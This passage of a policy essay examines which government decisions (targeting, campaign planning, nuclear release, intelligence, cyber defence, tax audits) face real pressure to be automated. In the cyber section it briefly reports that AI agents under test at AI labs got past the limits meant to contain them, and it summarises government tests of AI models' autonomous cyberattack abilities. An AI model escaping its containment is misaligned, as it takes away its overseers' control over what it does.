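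Surprise lasts only a few hours, which is a reason for a fast pace against targets the enemy can move, such as missile launchers, aircraft and leaders. The first day's strikes, for example, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Buildings can't move, so officers can check them before a war starts and keep the target list current. A country that expects to be attacked has even more reason to do this in peacetime, because it won't choose when the war starts.

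Accuracy is another reason to treat moving and fixed targets separately. Military Times reports that Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. Current versions are probably better. CSIS describes a dramatic improvement since the 2023 and 2024 exercises but gives no newer error rate. A commander might accept a 60% chance of being right about a launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but she has little reason to accept it for a building that will still be there tomorrow.

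Strikes on moving targets therefore often pass the test for competitive pressure, while strikes on fixed ones rarely do. Whether Maven has already automated either kind depends on how often officers reject its proposals. Commanders say that people make the final decision, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's wartime performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Pentagon's move to replace Anthropic's language models in Maven doesn't answer the question, because it only changes the supplier. A congressional committee could ask for the rejection rate in closed session. It could also ask commanders to run the planted-error test on a practice target list, for example by including a former barracks that is now a clinic.

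### Campaign planning

Planning a campaign means deciding what to achieve, in what order and with which forces. No published experiment has tested whether AI does this better than people. The closest evidence comes from the US Air Force, which ran three experiments in 2025 on smaller problems, such as how to attack a given set of targets. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH.

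| Experiment | People without AI | Software | Quality of the software's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Baseline | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Similar to people's overall, with some subtle errors |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute | 97% workable for the best tool |

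In DASH-1, crews worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then through a similar one with prototype software, according to ExecutiveGov. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice. In the second experiment, seven teams, six of them from companies, had two weeks to build software that matches weapons to targets. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and Claude concluded that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

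Officers would take far longer to check AI-generated solutions than the software takes to produce them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours to read a single company's output. In practice she would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so most of the decision would be automated.

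The third experiment produced the most impressive result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives the figures of 48% and 97%. But the 97% belongs to the best of several tools, whose developers had reworked all the briefing material into a form it could use. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, some outside their training. One participant had two years' experience and had never worked with electronic warfare. The crews could not use classified data, so they had to work without the networks and figures they knew.

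These conditions make 48% a poor estimate of what experienced officers could achieve with their own data and good conventional tools. A legislature would need to compare the software with officers equipped that way before a reversal. The result still has some value, because war also involves stress and unfamiliar problems, and the software started from the same 20 or so pages as the people did.

The time saving is also smaller when measured against the whole planning process. Ohlund's team divides planning into 13 steps, and the software performed one of them. If every step took 19 minutes, a plan would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save 18 minutes, or about 7%. The Air Force hopes to build software for the other steps too, but none of the tools in DASH-3 was ready for real operations. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*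 describes a later experiment but gives no times or error rates. In it, Ohlund said that future rounds would include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Campaign planning involves problems of this kind.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) explain in *Prediction and Judgment* why such problems are hard to automate. They treat AI as a way to make predictions with little effort, where prediction means filling in missing information from data. A decision also requires judgement, which they define as working out what matters and how much. When prediction becomes easier, whatever people use along with it becomes more valuable, so AI should make human judgement more important in war. They expect automation to work where data is good and the goal is clear, but in war enemies interfere with the data and allies disagree about the goal.

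Models have improved enormously since this argument was made in 2022, but a government must still decide how many of its soldiers' lives it would sacrifice to end a blockade, and whether it would rather have a weak enemy or a stable neighbour. Even if newer models can reason about goals as well as predict, as supporters of faster command might argue, people will still disagree about what their country wants, and someone has to answer for the choice.

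The Iran war fits their argument, though one war can't prove it. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. By July their commander reported that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively under blockade, according to O'Connor. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told him that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The war might have gone worse without Maven, but supplying targets faster did not give the United States a way to end it.

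In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) trace the same confusion through earlier wars. Precision weapons rose from 8% of American munitions used in the 1991 Gulf War to 68% in the 2003 Iraq war. Yet in 2003 precision strikes on senior Iraqi leaders failed to kill them and killed more than 100 bystanders. Hitting within a metre of the coordinates doesn't help if the data behind them is wrong. The examples are selective, and less precise bombs might have killed more bystanders without killing the leaders either. But the examples give a good reason to judge planning software by whether it helps achieve the war's aims, which DASH did not measure.

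Some decisions in a military campaign are urgent, such as diverting aircraft when an airfield comes under attack. A state can treat these as exposed to competitive pressure and still let officers decide the campaign's goals. Taking a few more hours to set those goals rarely helps the enemy, especially when planning starts before the war.

### Nuclear release

Nuclear release resembles missile defence in how little time there may be to decide. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. After the warning reaches the president, he might have only minutes to order a launch before the warheads arrive.

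An attacker gains from his delay only if it destroys the weapons that would strike back. The United States keeps submarines at sea that an enemy can't count on finding, and they could retaliate hours or days later. A slow president therefore gives an attacker much less than a slow ship's crew does. On the other side is the chance of launching because of a false alarm. Automation would make sense only if

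*p* × *L* > *q* × *F*

where *p* × *L* is the lag penalty, *q* is the yearly chance of a mistaken launch that automation adds, and *F* is the loss it would cause. Both losses are nuclear wars, so the comparison comes down mostly to the two probabilities. Submarines keep *p* very low, because an attacker must expect retaliation whether or not the president is quick. Nobody knows *q*, but false alarms do happen. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong.

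Delay is more dangerous for a state with a few land-based missiles and no submarines. It can reduce that danger by hiding or moving its missiles, which doesn't add to the risk of accidental war.

Rivals have also shown that they can limit this race. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement created no inspections, did not include Russia and left open how far AI may shape the warnings a president sees. If a president has six minutes and a screen that reports an attack with 99% confidence, he may only confirm a decision that software has prepared. Human control would then require warning officers who can question the software's report, and a nuclear force that can survive long enough for them to do so. The public text of Hegseth's memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons.

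### Personnel and supply

Hegseth's order extends well beyond combat, promising commercial AI models to three million civilian and military staff and calling for AI agents to transform office work. The pressure to automate office work is domestic, since enemies gain little if a promotion board takes another month or a clerk takes a week to correct someone's pay.

The competitive pressure to keep military supply automated is stronger in war than in peacetime. Courtney gives the example of software that predicts when an aircraft engine will need maintenance. In peacetime a late repair leads to extra expense and lost training hours, which a larger stock of spare parts can partly prevent. In war an enemy can bomb a depot and benefit from every hour it takes to reroute fuel and ammunition. Maven has already spread to logistics, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. A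 legislature could return routine ordering to supply officers and keep software for wartime routing, but the officers would have to practise with the software regularly, because an attack would leave them no time to learn it.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect administrative work to meet their two conditions for automation. If they are right, some of the military tasks that software does best face the least competitive pressure.

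### Sorting intelligence and judging intentions

Intelligence agencies collect far more than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. By that estimate, keeping up with Maxar's satellites alone would take about 31,000 analysts, and the Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect much more. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage.

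Sorting imagery and intercepted messages faces real competitive pressure to stay automated. If a government ended the automation, mostly the material would go unexamined, which would help a state moving missiles or an armed group preparing an ambush. The pressure exists even though most individual pictures are not urgent, because nobody knows in advance which ones are.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite imagery for the US government. In 2025 its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said it had begun to send out some intelligence products that no human had worked on. That may be reasonable for a count of ships in a port, but the danger grows when a commander treats the product as a finished assessment and nobody has checked whether the ships were real.

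Sorting software also determines which images analysts never see, much as fraud software determines which Medicare claims go unreviewed. An agency can estimate how much the software misses by having analysts check a random sample of the discarded images for military equipment.

Judging an adversary's intentions is different from observing its forces. In early 2022 both American and French intelligence services knew that Russia had massed troops around Ukraine. The Americans expected an invasion, while the French thought the consequences would deter Moscow. They disagreed about what Vladimir Putin was willing to accept, which satellite images can't show. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde cite a related warning from David Omand, a former head of British signals intelligence, that agencies may become better at counting what people do than at explaining why.

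CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. An analyst could use a model to list explanations she hadn't considered, then look for evidence that would distinguish between them. She would have time to disagree with the model's advice, because assessments of a foreign leader's plans usually develop over weeks. She would have less time if an attack might come within hours, but even then software can deliver the evidence immediately and leave her to interpret it.

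Deception makes it riskier to let software draw conclusions from intelligence. During the Vietnam War, the United States scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and used computers to find North Vietnamese supply convoys. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde describe the project as mildly successful at best and easy for the enemy to fool. Modern software uses many more sources, so an enemy has to fake several kinds of evidence at once, but the software can still be wrong while reporting high confidence. In 2021, an Air Force general described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Military Times.

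An enemy that learns what military software checks for can exploit its weaknesses repeatedly. It might park inflatable tanks where the software will count them in satellite images and hide the real ones under netting. Human analysts fall for decoys too, but an analyst who knows the opposing general may ask why he left his tanks in the open.

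## Cyber defence

Hackers probe government networks every day, even in peacetime, whereas a warship may go decades without facing a missile. They can strike on a holiday weekend, when few staff are at work, and they need only one way in. Suppose a software flaw affects 1,000 of a ministry's computers, and staff have a 99.9% chance of repairing each one in time. The chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

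A hacker who gets into a ministry's systems can copy a database within hours, and the ministry can't undo the theft. Cyber defence therefore has an obvious rival who benefits from delay. It is less clear which decisions must be made faster than people can make them.

### Exploitation and repair times

A flaw is a mistake in a program that an outsider can exploit. When the program's makers learn of one, they announce it and publish a fix, which everyone who runs the program has to install. Attackers read the announcements too, so they try to break in before slower organisations have installed the fix.

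Some attackers exploit flaws before they are announced. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attacks routinely begin before a fix exists. The mean may exaggerate the usual danger, because it excludes flaws that nobody exploited, and a few flaws that spies exploited in secret for months would pull it down. But the security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

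A 2026 attack on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, shows how fast an automated campaign can move. The attacker began four days after an August security warning and broke into the first victim less than four hours later, according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window*. The security firm GreyNoise identified victims at 395 organisations in 48 countries, but the attacker gained administrator control of the wider network at only 12.

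Most organisations repair their software much more slowly. In 2025, Verizon studied how more than 13,000 of them handled flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. The median full repair took 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, and organisations fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%, according to CyberScoop. The credit-rating firm Moody's found a median of 87 days in data from February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The two firms used different samples, so the figures don't show that repair times doubled. Neither figure covers government agencies alone.

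In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) shortened the deadline for US federal agencies to repair the worst security flaws to three days. The deadline applies when outsiders can reach the system, attackers are already exploiting the flaw, they can automate the whole attack, and success gives them control of the system. At one large agency only 1% of flaws were that urgent, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA official, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

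### A ministry's days of exposure

Imagine a ministry that can install fixes once a month, once a week or on the day they come out. If fixes appear on random days, the monthly schedule leaves an average wait of 15 days. How much of that wait is dangerous depends on when the attacks begin. If they begin *a* days after the fix and the ministry installs fixes every *C* days, the average time open to attack is

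(*C* − *a*)² / 2*C*

as long as *C* is larger than *a*. If attacks begin before the fix, the ministry is open to attack for all of that time plus the whole wait. The table uses four days after the fix, roughly as in the PaperCut case, and seven days before it, the mean in *M-Trends 2026*.

| Repair schedule | Average wait for installation | Days open if attacks begin 4 days after the fix | Days open if attacks begin 7 days before the fix |
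|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 days | 11.3 | 22 |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| Same day | 0.5 days | 0 | 7.5 |

Installing patches weekly instead of monthly removes nearly all the danger from the slower attacker. The ministry is still exposed to the faster attacker for more than a week, even if it installs each patch on the day of release, because no patch exists before then. During that time, it has to detect the break-in or take the system offline.

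None of these schedules requires software to make the decision. An official can approve an urgent update in minutes, and much of the delay comes from testing, fixed maintenance dates and confusion over who is responsible. In October 2026 developers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about three quarters of the websites whose language can be identified. According to The Business Times' *Government websites in Europe go dark as software flaw sparks security scramble*, the security firm Wordfence warned that automatic updates to WordPress sites would not install the fix and advised site owners to find out who updates PHP for them. An agency that doesn't know who is responsible for those updates will be slow to install them whether or not it uses AI.

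### AI in attack and defence

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. It measures each task by how long a human expert would need, then estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year.

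Two newer models then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more. AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up again, because its tests had become too easy to measure these models accurately. In a separate test, Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, succeeding in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other.

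Those networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-run ministry. But AISI limited the computing budget for the timed tasks, so those results understate what the models can do. Attackers don't have to wait long for similar tools either. Moody's cites an AISI estimate that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best ones, down from six to ten months.

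Defenders have improved as well. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws on their own. In the final in August 2025, the systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 repairs for such flaws. They submitted a repair in 45 minutes on average.

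DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per task, but tasks included finding a flaw or assessing a bug report as well as repairing a flaw, according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them repaired. That figure overstates the cost per repair for a single system, because the teams often duplicated each other's work. Even $8,300 would be a low price for closing a serious hole in software that thousands of agencies use. The teams went on to find 83 more flaws in real software by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

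The contest measured how well AI writes patches, but ministries mostly install patches written by others. Cutting the time to write a patch to 45 minutes helps little if a ministry then takes 43 days to install it. AI may also give agencies more patches to install. AI helped researchers find the PHP flaws, and the number of flaws found in 2026 is on track to roughly double the previous year's record, according to Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026).

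### When to wait for a person

When an alarm goes off, software can act at once or wait for an official. Waiting is costly if the alarm is genuine, and acting is costly if it is false. If the official would judge correctly, software should act alone only when

*g* × *W* > (1 − *g*) × *M*

where *g* is the chance that the alarm is genuine, *W* is the damage an attacker would do during the wait, and *M* is the cost of acting on a false alarm. The answer differs for the four main tasks in cyber defence: detecting intrusions, repairing software, disconnecting a public service and striking back.

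**Detecting intrusions.** Software has to do the first sorting of activity on a large network, and it can also cut off a single laptop that behaves suspiciously. Suppose waiting an hour for an analyst would let a real hacker do $50,000 of damage, while cutting off an innocent employee costs $200 in lost work. The software should then act alone if the alarm has more than a 0.4% chance of being genuine. People can investigate afterwards and reconnect the laptop. Detection and this kind of small, reversible response are both exposed tasks.

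**Repairing software.** Mistakes in automated software repair can do much more damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. An agency can reduce this risk by trying an update on a few machines first, which takes hours rather than weeks.

CISA's guidance leaves time for human decisions even in an emergency. After an exploited flaw is listed, agencies have two hours to work out whether it needs the fastest response and up to 24 hours to save evidence and install critical fixes, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The guidance also warns that moving too soon can destroy evidence or alert the attacker, so the timing calls for judgement about the particular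 system. Officials could therefore decide when to repair a hospital database or a payment system and let software update ordinary laptops. Competitive pressure requires agencies to install fixes quickly, but an agency with staff on call can approve the important ones within a day.

On 21 October 2026, government bodies in Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland, the Czech Republic and Japan took websites or online services down because of flaws in PHP. Some did so before a fix existed. The German digital ministry knew of no security incidents, and Finland's state IT centre had found no attempt to exploit the flaws, according to The Korea Times' *Govts, companies take websites offline over PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). The Dutch shutdowns included DigiD, the service people use to prove their identity to the government online.

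These precautions may have been right even where nobody attacked, but they hurt anyone who needed the services that day. Suppose wrongly disconnecting an identity service costs $2 million, and leaving it connected for another hour during a real attack costs $1 million. Software should then disconnect the service on its own only if the alarm is more than two-thirds likely to be genuine. If an official can check the alarm within the hour, waiting is usually better. Automatic disconnection also lets anyone who can set off the alarm shut down the service without breaking in.

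The October shutdowns came within about a day of the PHP developers' advance notice, so human decisions were reasonably fast once officials had a warning. Some attackers acted sooner, and Mondaq's *Be Prepared* (2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the public disclosure. But software waiting for the same notice would also have lost most of those days. Officials can save further time by agreeing in advance which services may go offline and who can order it, just as a ship's captain can set limits for automatic fire before an attack.

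Retaliation has the weakest case for automation because it is hard to know who attacked. When hackers disabled Ukraine's state registers in December 2024, the deputy prime minister blamed Russia the same day. A month later, investigators still had only suspects, including a group linked to Russian military intelligence, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. In January 2025, hackers hit Slovakia's land registry, and a Slovak minister claimed "strong indications" that the attack came from Ukraine, though it was unclear who was behind it. Software that retaliated on that evidence could have started a conflict between Slovakia and Ukraine.

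Waiting to strike back does little harm by comparison. Retaliation doesn't restore a deleted database, and a government can punish an attacker weeks later. Disrupting an attacker's computers during an attack might limit the damage, but the defender can often do the same by blocking the connection on its own side.

Another reason for caution is that in 2026, according to Moody's, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic got past the limits meant to contain them. The agents were not working for criminals or hostile states, and Moody's noted that nobody had publicly documented a campaign by attackers on a comparable scale. But an agent with permission to attack one server might go on to attack others, so an agency that lets an agent isolate laptops should make sure the agent has no access to tools for attacking anyone else.

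### Automated systems as targets

In cyber defence, governments face real competitive pressure to keep detection automated. But an attacker can also gain from a government's dependence on its computers. The attack on Ukraine shows how much that gain depends on fallback capacity, meaning the staff, skills and records that let an agency work without its usual system.

Hackers hit nearly 60 Ukrainian national databases on 19 December 2024, according to *Ukraine war* (2025) by RIA, Estonia's cybersecurity authority. Officials promised to restore them in two weeks, but the last critical registers took more than a month. The dates below come from Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register* (2025), an earlier Ukrainska Pravda report, and NV's *Ukrainian state registers resume operations after cyberattack by Russia* (2025).

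| Date | Days after the attack | What resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December | 11 | Three registers that notaries use |
| 4 January | 16 | Digital records of births, marriages, divorces, name changes and deaths |
| 5 January (planned) | 17 | Data exchange with tax, pension and defence bodies, and some services in Diia, the government's app |
| 20 January | 32 | Registers of property, debt enforcement, bankruptcy and criminal convictions |

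The outage also disrupted draft deferments. Until 5 January, parents of three children under 18 could not use Diia to apply to defer their military service.

Civil registry offices coped better than the property market. They recorded births, marriages and deaths on paper, and the certificates remained valid while staff entered them into the restored database, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine restores major database affected in Russian cyberattack*. Property sales had no paper substitute, because nobody could legally buy, sell or take a long lease on property without the register, as Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) explains. Notaries were still waiting for access on 20 January.

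Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Olha Stefanishyna, said the attackers had tried to undermine "the functionality of the state" and had failed. She had an obvious reason to say so, and people whose house sales fell through might disagree. Her account is more convincing for the offices that could return to paper, where the attack caused delay and extra work but didn't stop the service.

The attack on the registers shows how a rival can gain when an agency can't work without its computers. Suppose an agency uses software to decide 1,000 applications a day and loses it for 32 days. If no official can decide a case unaided, 32,000 people are left waiting. If officials can decide 400 a day by hand, the number falls to 19,200, and the attacker gains less for the same effort. The attack doesn't show that officials make better decisions than software, because the registers only stored records and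 did not decide cases.

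## Tax collection

Tax evaders can exploit a government's weaknesses without breaking into its computers. If a tax office stopped checking returns against employers' records, some people would hide income in the next filing season. Rival states would gain too, but only after lower revenue had weakened the country's armed forces, which could take decades. A tax agency that wants to stay automated can cite pressure from evaders or from rival states, but it should say which, because evaders benefit from poor checks and rival states benefit from a weaker military.

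### Revenue and military power

Tilly argued that war led European rulers to build tax systems, but he did not test whether states with more revenue won more often. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, collected data on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. They compared the revenues of the states on each side and estimated how much having more revenue improved a state's chance of victory.

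In their model, two rulers decide how much to invest in central tax collection, knowing that the winner of a war will take the loser's revenue. If the rulers collect *A* and *B* and are otherwise equal, the first one wins with probability

*A*ᵏ / (*A*ᵏ + *B*ᵏ)

where *k* is the importance of money in war. If *k* is zero, both have an even chance. If the first ruler collects twice as much as the second, he wins 67% of the time when *k* is 1 and 80% when *k* is 2. A low *k* makes tax reform a poor investment, because a poorer neighbour may well capture the proceeds. A high *k* leads united countries to invest heavily, while countries whose nobles or regions resist central taxes may give up the race.

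The battles broadly fit the model. Until 1650 the richer side won less than half the time. Cannon, new fortresses and standing armies made war far more expensive, and after 1650 the richer side consistently won more often. Across the whole period, when the richer side's revenue advantage was one standard deviation larger, its chance of winning was 62.8% rather than 54.5%.

The evidence that money became more important is weaker than the simple comparison suggests. The regression for the years before 1650 includes only 38 battles, and the difference between the two periods' estimates is smaller than the margin of error. The overall effect of a small change in revenue is also modest. By Gennaioli and Voth's main estimate, losing 1% of its revenue would have lowered a state's chance of winning a battle by about 0.2 percentage points.

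The states in the study differed by much more than 1%. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to only 5% by 1780, when Poland's neighbours were dividing up its territory. Prussia more than doubled the tax it collected in Silesia after conquering the province in 1740. Historians generally attribute this increase to replacing private tax collectors with salaried officials and suppressing the regional assemblies. Skilled officials therefore helped make a state competitive, but rulers at the time did not have software as an alternative.

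These results are only a loose guide to the present. Gennaioli and Voth describe them as correlations and note that armies after the French Revolution relied more on mass conscription. Governments in the period they study regularly spent 80% or more of their budgets on war, while the United States now spends about 13% of its federal budget on defence. If a government spread a revenue loss evenly across its budget, its armed forces would therefore bear much less of the loss now than they would have then.

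A modern government can also borrow to cover the loss, within limits. Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has warned that defence needs, ageing populations and interest payments are straining budgets while "Revenue collection is not keeping pace" (DevelopmentAid, *Governments advance tax reforms in 2025 as fiscal pressures mount*).

A foreign state could gain from a large and lasting fall in another country's tax revenue, but it would gain almost nothing if a tax office took an extra month to decide on penalties. Large losses could start small, because honest taxpayers may begin to cheat when they see others get away with it. But a government has years to notice this and change course, as long as it keeps measuring how much tax people evade. That requires auditors who check a random sample of returns.

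States also compete for companies and investors, but mainly through tax rates and rules. The average combined corporate tax rate across many major economies was 21.2% in 2025 and had barely changed for three years (Pinner, 2026, *OECD Says Corporate Tax Rates Stayed Flat At 21.2% In 2025*), but governments continued to offer special incentives for research, AI and defence, according to DevelopmentAid. A company choosing between two countries has little reason to care whether an official or a program selects returns for audit. It may prefer the country with weaker audits, so competition for capital could push a government to enforce its tax laws less. This competition gives governments a better reason to automate services that companies want, such as fast refunds, than to automate audit selection.

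### The spread of AI in tax offices

Tax offices have adopted AI quickly. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025*, which covers 58 countries and territories, reports that 9% of tax administrations used AI in 2016 and 69% in 2023, when another 24% were introducing it. In a related survey for 2024, 74% used AI to detect evasion and fraud and 64% used it to assess risk, though these two percentages appear to count only administrations that already use AI.

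All the figures come from the tax offices themselves. They don't show how often officials overrule the software, or that evaders forced tax offices to adopt it. Domestic pressure was also strong, since 60% of administrations reported falling staff numbers, and the number of people in the labour force per tax employee grew by about 15% between 2014 and 2023, according to the OECD.

It is also unclear how much money AI brings in. Over the same decade, the extra tax that audits identified fell significantly for the main taxes. The OECD suggests that better services and fear of detection may have made taxpayers more honest. But the fall could also have happened because audits got worse at finding evasion, so it doesn't show whether AI helped.

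Japan's tax agency built a model that predicts when people who owe tax will answer the phone. According to the OECD, the share who answered from July 2023 to June 2024 was 8.6 percentage points higher than without AI. More answered calls are useful to a debt collector, but the figure doesn't measure how much tax people paid. The model only helps to schedule calls, so officials could use it and still decide what to demand from each person.

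### Matching returns with other records

A tax office can compare a person's return with information from employers, banks and customers. Evaders would benefit more from a return to manual work in this task than in any other. IRS estimates suggest that Americans fail to report about 1% of their wages, which employers report to the IRS, but 55% of income on which the IRS gets little or no outside information. Part of the difference is because employers also withhold tax from wages. Still, outside records deter cheating only if the tax office compares them with returns.

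People would struggle to match tax returns against outside records on a national scale. If a country had 100 million taxpayers and three outside records for each, a clerk who took one minute per record would need 5 million hours, the yearly work of more than 3,000 people. The clerks would use almost no judgement, because they would mostly be checking whether two numbers were equal. Matching is therefore an exposed task, and the public would gain very little from returning it to people. An ordinary program can often do the matching without AI.

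Human judgement becomes useful once the program finds a discrepancy. The taxpayer may have hidden income, but an employer may also have typed the wrong number, or someone may have worked under the taxpayer's stolen identity. Software can send a letter asking for an explanation, and an official can read the reply before the agency demands money. An evader gains little from the delay if the agency already has the record and charges interest.

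Tax authorities have less time to catch value-added tax (VAT) fraud. Businesses charge VAT on their sales and pass it to the government, so a fraudster can set up a company, collect the tax from customers and disappear before paying it. At an OECD conference in June 2026, tax policy adviser Hanna Lee said some authorities had used AI to cut the time they spend tracking VAT non-compliance from nine months to three (Bloomberg Government, *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says*, 2026).

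If a fraudulent company typically disappears after six months, an investigation that takes three months instead of nine leaves an official three months to review the evidence and act. According to the OECD, Italy's software maps trading partners to make suspicious chains of sales easier to see. An investigator can use such a map and still decide whether a chain is fraudulent.

### Choosing whom to audit

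Speed matters much less in choosing audits. The IRS usually has three years after someone files a return to demand more tax, so an evader gains nothing if an official takes an extra day to decide whom to audit. According to the OECD, Greece uses AI to look for undeclared swimming pools in satellite images, and a pool can remain as evidence for more than three years.

The competitive pressure on tax agencies is to be accurate. Officials can't read every return closely, and the IRS has sorted them by computer score for decades. But an agency also needs auditors to examine the returns the software selects.

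The IRS has been adding AI while losing auditors. It reported 10 AI uses in August 2022 and had 126 by June 2025, according to GAO. Actual growth was slower, because 42 of the 126 had started before June 2022 and the IRS listed many uses late. The two units that do most of the AI work spent over $58 million on it in fiscal year 2024. One of them, the research unit, spent over $28 million in 2025 and planned to spend $32 million in 2026.

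Between January and May 2025, the research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. A separate technology team lost half its staff and suspended its support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The IRS also lost nearly a third of its audit staff, according to the personal finance site Money (2026). One official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for ranking returns because the programme might have nobody left to conduct the audits.

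IRS officials also warned GAO that fewer audits would mean less data for training AI. A model learns which returns are suspicious from the results of past audits, and it needs new results when tax laws change and evaders adapt. An agency that replaces its auditors with software can therefore make the software worse. It also loses the people who could do the work if the software failed.

Cutting human audits can reduce tax revenue. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, used IRS time logs and accounts to study in-person audits of individuals' returns for 2010 to 2014. Each dollar spent on these audits initially raised an average of $2.17, counting spending on managers, buildings and computers as well as auditors' pay.

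| Taxpayer's income | Average cost of an audit | Initial revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 |

Average revenue per audit could overstate what additional audits would raise if the IRS already audits the most profitable cases. Boning and colleagues checked this using a 40% fall in audit rates between the 2010 and 2014 tax years. If the agency had dropped its least productive audits, revenue per hour from the rest should have risen. It stayed about the same, which suggests that the lost audits would have been about as productive as those that remained.

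People also pay more tax in the years after an audit. Boning and colleagues estimated this effect from audits that the IRS had assigned at random, and found that the later payments were worth 3.2 times the initial audit revenue. Their 2025 paper reports that, with those payments included, an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes raises more than $12, compared with about $5 for people in the bottom half.

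At that return, the research unit's planned $32 million would eventually raise about $384 million if the IRS spent it on audits of high earners instead. AI could be worth more if it helped the remaining auditors find much better cases. But the IRS would have to measure that gain, and GAO found that more than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory had no explanation of how the software was supposed to benefit the agency.

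The audit study shows how expensive it is for Congress to leave the IRS short of auditors. Officials in the study already had computer scores to help them, so it doesn't show that they could choose whom to audit well without software.

Somebody also has to decide what the software should look for. Auditing people in the bottom half of the income distribution costs about a third as much as auditing those in the top 0.1%. Software designed to maximise the number of audits within a fixed budget would therefore target poorer taxpayers, while software designed to maximise revenue per dollar spent would target the rich. The facts about evasion don't determine which goal to choose, and a legislature can make that choice without giving evaders any advantage.

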